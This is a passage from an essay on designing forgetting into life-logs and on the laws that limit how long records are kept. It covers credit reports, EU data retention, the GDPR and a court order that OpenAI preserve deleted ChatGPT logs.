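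O'Hara and colleagues called "programming imperfections into the system" an unrealistic suggestion about life-logs. They described the proposal as deliberate random error, but that is only part of it, and the work on databases suggests that fading, at least, is practical. Their more interesting objection is that people protect their privacy better when they can see what is publicly known about them. Distorting a person's own log would make that harder and leave everyone else's records of them intact.

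Allen's own remedy, as O'Hara and colleagues report it, was simpler: nobody should have to keep a life-log, and those who do should own it and be free to delete anything they like. This puts nothing false into the record, and it lets Elahi keep his alibi and Mrs B her pictures. But deleting is a lot of work, and O'Hara and colleagues doubted that people would find the time to remove every trace of a drunken exploit or an ex. People also have to look at painful records again to delete them, which is presumably why *Design for forgetting* recommended tools that would gather the relevant items automatically.

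Automatic fading has another advantage over deletion by hand. Dodge and Kitchin asked whether a court might treat a deletion as a sign of guilt. If every life-log lost its details on the same schedule, a court could infer nothing about the owner from a missing detail. This seems to be the best argument for building forgetting into the machine, although it holds only if the schedule is standard and few people switch the fading off.

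It still falls short of what Dodge and Kitchin claimed. In 2005 they wrote that building in fallibility "is the only way" to ensure that people can forget and that totalitarian discipline does not take hold. By 2007 this had become "it seems to us the only way", which is more modest in tone but still rules out every alternative, including deletion by the owner and not recording in the first place. They also predicted that people might oppose life-logs that lacked fallibility. People did object to the first version of Recall, but Microsoft's changes left its pictures as exact as before.

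Andreas Pfitzmann (2010), a computer scientist in Dresden, objected that nobody can make forgetting reliable across a network like the internet. He made the argument in *Since the bad guys will retain all data they can get anyway*, slides for a conference panel in Brussels. If one person's computer forgets and another's doesn't, the second person gains an advantage, so he thought the first would be "stupid" to let their computer forget. His research group had discussed the idea around 1986 and dropped it for this reason. He also warned that expiry dates chosen by users are themselves sensitive data, which fits what van Heerde and colleagues had found about personal schedules.

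Pfitzmann's argument is strong where two people may later dispute the same event, as with the owner and the friend. It is weaker for the many parts of a life-log that nobody else recorded, such as a heart rate or a walk taken alone, because that information may be gone once the owner's log fades. A thief who copied the log earlier would still have exact records, but only of what had not yet faded at the time. Van Heerde and colleagues point out that an attacker who wanted a long and exact history would have to keep coming back, which would make the attacker easier to detect.

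Pfitzmann preferred to prevent others from collecting personal data at all, and ranked agreements on retention periods last among his six priorities. Of the article's six kinds of forgetting, absentmindedness is closest to his preference, because a switched-off sensor records no data that could be copied or stolen.

Manufacturers have much the same problem as Pfitzmann's two computer users. A company that sells a forgetful life-log has to compete with products that remember everything, and most buyers want a life-log because they are tired of forgetting. Dodge and Kitchin hoped that designers would build in forgetting from the bottom up, without waiting for legislation, but they did not explain why any one company would be the first to do so.

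## Forgetting by rule: how long data may be kept

A law could settle which company goes first by making every company forget on the same terms. Dodge and Kitchin preferred bottom-up design to legislation or company policy. They didn't really argue for this preference, but one reason for it is that a rule guarding a perfect record works only until somebody changes or breaks it, and the record can still be read.

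A law can also make people destroy records or stop using them, and some laws did so long before anyone built a life-log. Dodge and Kitchin cited an article about such laws but discussed it only in passing.

### Debts, juvenile records and credit reports

In December 1997 Swiss mobile phone users learned that their operator, Swisscom, continuously registered where their phones were, to within a few hundred metres. A network needs this information to connect a call, but Swisscom kept it for six to eighteen months. Blanchette and Johnson, in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002), used the case to distinguish who may see a record from how long it is kept. They thought writers on privacy had concentrated on access and neglected retention. Even if Swisscom had let only one engineer see the locations, it would still have had months of location records to hand over if a court asked.

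Offices that used paper forgot a great deal unintentionally, because cabinets cost money and old files were hard to find, so people threw them away. Cheap digital storage reversed this, though not everywhere. Blanchette and Johnson mention that Westchester County in New York still had its first book of records, from 1684, but could no longer read its computer tapes from 1977.

Blanchette and Johnson then looked at three areas of American law that give people a fresh start. In bankruptcy, a single filing brings together everything the debtor owns and stops creditors from racing one another to seize it. A judge then signs a discharge, which cancels debts the person could not pay. Creditors also benefit from this orderly process, and they doubted that sympathy for debtors alone would have produced it.

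The law on juvenile crime enforces forgetting by destroying the record. Under the 1996 Virginia rules that Dodge and Kitchin quote, the state automatically expunged a juvenile's record when the person turned 29 if the offence would have been a felony for an adult. It could expunge records of other offences at 19, provided five years had passed since the person's last contact with the court. The state hoped that expungement would help the person become a law-abiding adult.

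A discharge cancels a debt but doesn't hide the bankruptcy, so credit reports needed their own rule. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of the early 1970s required credit bureaus to leave old information out of their reports after fixed periods. The general limit for adverse information was seven years. Reports for large loans, large life insurance policies and better-paid jobs were exempt.

The credit bureau Equifax found a way around the limit. When it believed it had damaging information that was too old to report, it added a note saying the Act barred it from reporting on a particular job before a certain date. A judge at the Federal Trade Commission found that this broke the law. The note contained nothing specific about the applicant, but an employer could easily guess what it meant. This is another reason for a forgetting schedule to apply to everybody, including people with nothing to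 hide.

These laws count against Dodge and Kitchin's claim that building in fallibility seemed "the only way" to let people rework their past, because they give people a second chance without making anyone's record false. But the laws are narrow, and Blanchette and Johnson reported a warning that all three were weakening, as courts tried more juveniles as adults and unregulated information services got around the limits on credit bureaus.

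### Expiry dates

In April 2007, a month after the life-log article appeared online, Mayer-Schönberger's *Useful Void* (2007) proposed making forgetting the default for digital data in general. He argued that remembering had been hard for most of human history and that digital technology had made it easier than forgetting. For instance, people keep bad photographs because choosing which ones to delete takes too long.

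Mayer-Schönberger proposed giving data an expiry date. In *Teaching Computers How to Forget* that May, Schneier explained that a law would require software makers to build in forgetting and make it the default. A music shop such as iTunes could keep a customer's purchase history only for a period set by law, unless the customer wanted it kept longer. A camera would set each picture to expire after a year or two, but the user could keep a picture by changing its date to 10,000 years away. In Big Think's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, Mayer-Schönberger compared the expiry date to other details a computer already stores about a file, such as its name and creation date.

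Built-in forgetting and expiry dates leave the decision to different people. In Dodge and Kitchin's life-log, the designer would choose the methods and the software would apply them, sometimes at random. Mayer-Schönberger wanted the user to choose the expiry date, and to stop and consider how long a piece of information would be worth having. Blanchette, reviewing his later book *Delete* (2009), quotes him as saying that the goal was not to get the problem out of people's minds by "delegating it to technology".

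The two proposals also differ in how they affect the accuracy of records. A photograph with a two-year expiry date stays sharp until it is deleted. Expiry adds nothing false to the archive, so people can still rely on whatever remains. But an exact record can do a lot of harm in two years, and gradual blurring would reduce that harm earlier.

An expiry date on one person's photograph doesn't delete a copy that a friend made without the date, and a forgetful life-log doesn't affect the friend's log. A law has some advantage here because it can impose the same duty on everyone who holds a copy, although somebody still has to find them.

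Blanchette questioned whether digital memory was as durable as Mayer-Schönberger assumed. Disks fail, people back up their files badly, and file formats go out of use. The correction is fair, but accidental decay is a poor substitute for deliberate forgetting, because a disk failure is as likely to destroy the wedding pictures as the embarrassing ones, and a company with good backups may lose neither.

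Others objected to deletion as a default. In *Remembering and forgetting in the digital age*, Thouvenin, Burkert and colleagues (2016) compared deleting information with pulling down a historic building, because deletion is irreversible and nobody can predict what later generations will need. They wanted institutions to store information by default, protect people by restricting who could see it or how they could use it, and delete it only if no alternative could be applied. Future historians would benefit, but the people in the records would have to trust every later holder to respect the restrictions.

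### Forgetting and being forgotten

In *Forgetting Footprints, Shunning Shadows* (2011), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops explained why people making these proposals so often misunderstand one another. He distinguished a person's interest in forgetting their own past from their interest in having others forget it. Someone who deletes an old diary is pursuing the first interest, while someone who asks a newspaper to stop printing their name beside a twenty-year-old conviction is pursuing the second.

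A forgetful life-log mostly helps with the records people keep about themselves. It can stop its owner from dwelling on an old quarrel, and it leaves less for an outsider to seize, but it can't change what a bank or a phone company has on file. Koops called the data people create themselves their "digital footprints" and the data others create about them their "data shadows", which are close to what Dodge and Kitchin called the capta shadow. He cited an estimate that the shadows were already larger than the footprints.

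The same distinction complicates expiry dates. In Koops's example, Bob uploads a photograph of himself and a drunken Alice, and Carol adds Alice's name to it. The software might ask Bob and Carol to choose expiry dates, but they would choose to suit themselves, and Alice would have no say. Koops doubted that people would think carefully about dates even for their own data. He expected many to choose "infinity" in case they wanted the picture one day.

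Koops preferred rules about how others may use old information. If Alice applied for a job, the employer would have to disregard the photograph, much as a court disregards evidence it has excluded. The employer could still claim that another candidate was better, but would have to give reasons that Alice could challenge. He pointed to a German bill that would have barred employers from consulting Facebook when recruiting, while letting them look at professional sites such as LinkedIn.

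This would be easier to introduce than a general duty to delete, and it deals directly with the harm. Its weakness is that the employer has already seen the picture. Alice would have to show that it influenced the decision, which would be hard if the employer gave a plausible reason.

### European law on keeping and erasing

In 2006 the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive to help the police investigate serious crime. It required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they had said. Each country had to set a retention period of between six months and two years.

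The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (April 2014). The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive went much further than necessary. The directive covered practically everybody, including people with no connection to any crime. It set no clear limits on when the authorities could look at the records, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access first. It also didn't match the retention period to the usefulness of different kinds of data, and its safeguards against abuse were too weak. The judges thought such retention would probably make people feel they were under constant surveillance, and Dodge and Kitchin raise much the same worry when they discuss the panopticon.

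The general rules on personal data favour forgetting. Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, forbids organisations to keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than their purpose requires. They may keep it longer for archiving in the public interest, for research or for statistics, if they take suitable precautions.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs it, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that the person wants links and copies removed. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data for free expression, a legal duty, public health, archiving, research or a legal claim.

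One of Koops's complaints about the older law was that a person who objected to the use of their data had to show compelling grounds. Under the GDPR, the organisation generally has to show compelling grounds for continuing. But people still can't set an expiry date that binds everyone, and the rule that data be kept "no longer than necessary" gives a lot of discretion to an organisation that describes its purpose vaguely.

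The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal or household uses of data. A life-log kept at home for personal use would therefore largely escape the storage limit, and its data would be erased or blurred only if the log were designed to do so. This is the strongest case for Dodge and Kitchin's bottom-up approach. When a company runs the log, their approach can conflict with the GDPR's requirement that organisations keep personal data accurate. The company could delete an old journey or reduce it to the name of a city, but it would have trouble defending software that deliberately moved the journey to the wrong street.

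Since 2014 the EU has had no common rule on keeping telecoms records for the police. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that national rules vary and that some countries have no general duty to retain data. Italy in effect allows retention for 72 months for some serious crimes, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice lets governments require general retention of traffic and location data to protect national security, but to fight serious crime they have to target retention, for example at particular people or places.

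The European Commission (2025) promised to assess whether the EU needed new rules and suggested that a proposal might follow by mid-2026. By July it had not published the assessment, and González Vidal and Mildebrath thought the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. The German government wants internet providers to store IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for three months. The bill was still before parliament on 16 November, when Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members to reject it. Opponents instead propose a "quick freeze", in which a company preserves data it already has once the police suspect somebody.

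Another case could loosen the court's limits. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed in September that countries could require general retention if companies kept the different kinds of data strictly apart, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's life. He found that a Belgian law failed this test. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. The proposal would prohibit the linking that makes a life-log useful. Gordon Bell could find a forgotten document only because his system had linked it to his trip to Boston.

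In October, the Council of the EU announced that member state governments had also agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). This position doesn't change the GDPR by itself.

There is little evidence that keeping telecoms records helps the police. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that in a 2020 study for the Commission, law enforcement bodies couldn't supply reliable figures on how often such records had decided a case. They also describe a 2026 study of 11 member states, covering 2000 to 2019, which found that crime fell after countries introduced retention, but not until at least a year later. The fall seemed to come from people believing they were under surveillance rather than from more arrests.

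That finding gives some support to the weakest premise of the panopticon argument, that people discipline themselves when they expect to be recorded. But it concerns crime, which many people would like to see reduced. Crime rates can't show whether anyone also stayed away from a protest or avoided calling a journalist.

### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence.

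OpenAI objected, but the order stayed in force until the parties agreed to end it. Judge Wang approved their agreement on 9 October, ending OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions, but it still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

Most of the affected users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. They had pressed delete, and the company's policy had told them what would happen next, but a judge could override both. This supports Dodge and Kitchin's distrust of policies that govern perfect records. Built-in forgetting would also have been vulnerable if OpenAI had run it on its own servers, because a judge could presumably have suspended blurring as well as deletion.

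The order did not affect business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their conversations, because there was nothing to preserve. A log on each user's own computer would also have been harder to reach, since the publishers would have had to pursue the users one by one.

### What became of the proposal

Kitchin and Dodge returned to pervasive computing in their book *Code/Space* (2011) and kept the idea of an ethics of forgetting. The book covers software in everyday life more generally, with life-logs as one example among many.

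In January 2016 Kitchin wrote *Getting smarter about smart cities*, a report on data privacy and security for the Irish government's Data Protection Unit. It recommends technical, legal and managerial measures, including strong encryption, privacy by design, collecting less data, staff training and advisory boards. Its main recommendations do not include built-in forgetting in the 2007 sense, with its deliberate errors. The report relies heavily on the kind of regulation and organisational policy that the 2007 article had passed over.

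Kitchin may not have changed his mind. The report deals with records that councils and companies hold about city residents, such as water meter readings, which would be useless if they were believable but invented. Still, when he advised a government, he recommended controls on true records.

The clearest sign of the article's influence on the retention debate is that Koops quoted its design proposal at length in 2011. He thought it offered something subtler than a choice between keeping and destroying data, though he considered such technologies "largely embryonic". His quotation includes the fading journey and the misrecorded coffee. It leaves out the passages on suggestibility and bias, in which the software rewrites whole routes, so a lawyer who knew the article only from Koops would think it less radical than it is.

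Mayer-Schönberger, like Dodge and Kitchin, feared a panopticon and wanted machines to forget, but the fact that both published in 2007 doesn't show that either borrowed from the other. The GDPR's storage limit can't have come from Dodge and Kitchin's article, because it repeats a clause of the EU's 1995 data protection directive almost word for word. France had a similar rule in 1978. Blanchette and Johnson influenced Dodge and Kitchin, who cited them on the danger of an ultraconservative society and the value of institutions that forget.
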